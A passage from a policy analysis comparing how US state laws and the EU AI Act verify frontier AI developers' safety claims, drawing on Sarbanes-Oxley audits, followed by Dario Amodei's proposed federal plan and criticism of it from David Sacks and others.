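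SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a penalty for lying in self-reports that voluntary toolkits lack. But the law does not require developers to conclude each year whether their controls were effective, which is what makes Section 404(a) reports comparable. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the harm from a chatbot that gives one family the wrong dose would fall well below the threshold.

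New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection as common to the three states. Only Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

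The European Union's AI Act places broader duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

| Law | Self-report | Outside review | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documents for the Commission on request | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | Without undue delay |
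| California | Public framework and release reports | Not required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, from 2027 | Public framework and release reports | Not required | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Public framework and release reports | Yearly audit from 2028 | Required |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers let the Commission compare what a developer reported with what its model does. But the Commission chooses when to use them, so a model on sale in Europe may not have been officially tested.

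Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to verify what they say. They argue that the state still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* that, without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Lawfare reports that he objected to blanket restrictions on frontier AI and thought the bill out of step with the pace of the technology.

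The Illinois audits will be the closest AI has to a Section 404(b) attestation. The developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the developer complied with the law. Since the law lets each developer write its own safety framework, an audit could confirm that a company followed a weak one. The benefit of these audits will also be hard to measure. The Sarbanes-Oxley exemptions left thousands of unaudited companies for comparison, but the few large AI developers sell in every state, so the Illinois rule will likely cover nearly all of them at once. California's incident reports will not help outsiders much, because the state publishes only anonymised totals, which researchers cannot match to what a company had said about its controls.

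### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would go further than any of these American laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
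2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or further training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A much more capable model could not help to develop its successors until a waiting period had passed.
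5. The law would moderate how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

The second and third parts address the main weaknesses of a self-assessment. Testers would measure behaviour themselves, and an evaluator on the premises could see how staff respond to an alert that would never appear on a form. The waiting period in the fourth part is easy to verify because it has a start date and an end date. But somebody has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company that decides this for itself could avoid the wait.

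*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that help the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot. The Sarbanes-Oxley evidence supports him on fixed costs, which weighed most on small companies. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer at California's $500 million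 revenue threshold, but 20 per cent for a start-up with revenue of $5 million. A revenue threshold would address much of this objection, and the plan is aimed at frontier models. The drawback is that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, as VandeHei and Allen note, especially those people can download and strip of safeguards.

Other critics doubt that Amodei should write the rules. Karpf (2026) responded to his first essay on the subject, in September, with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan partly meets this objection, since Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution and that a single defecting company could endanger the public. Anthropic would still benefit if the rules suited its existing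 practices. Amodei also proposes tighter controls on chip exports and better protection of model weights, in answer to the worry that slower American development would help China catch up.

The plan may not become law soon. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that the new Democratic Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate. A federal law could also weaken outside review if it replaced state laws with milder requirements. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that a federal law override state laws only on the safety functions it covers. Those functions would probably include the Illinois audits, so the federal law would need an outside check at least as demanding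 as those audits.
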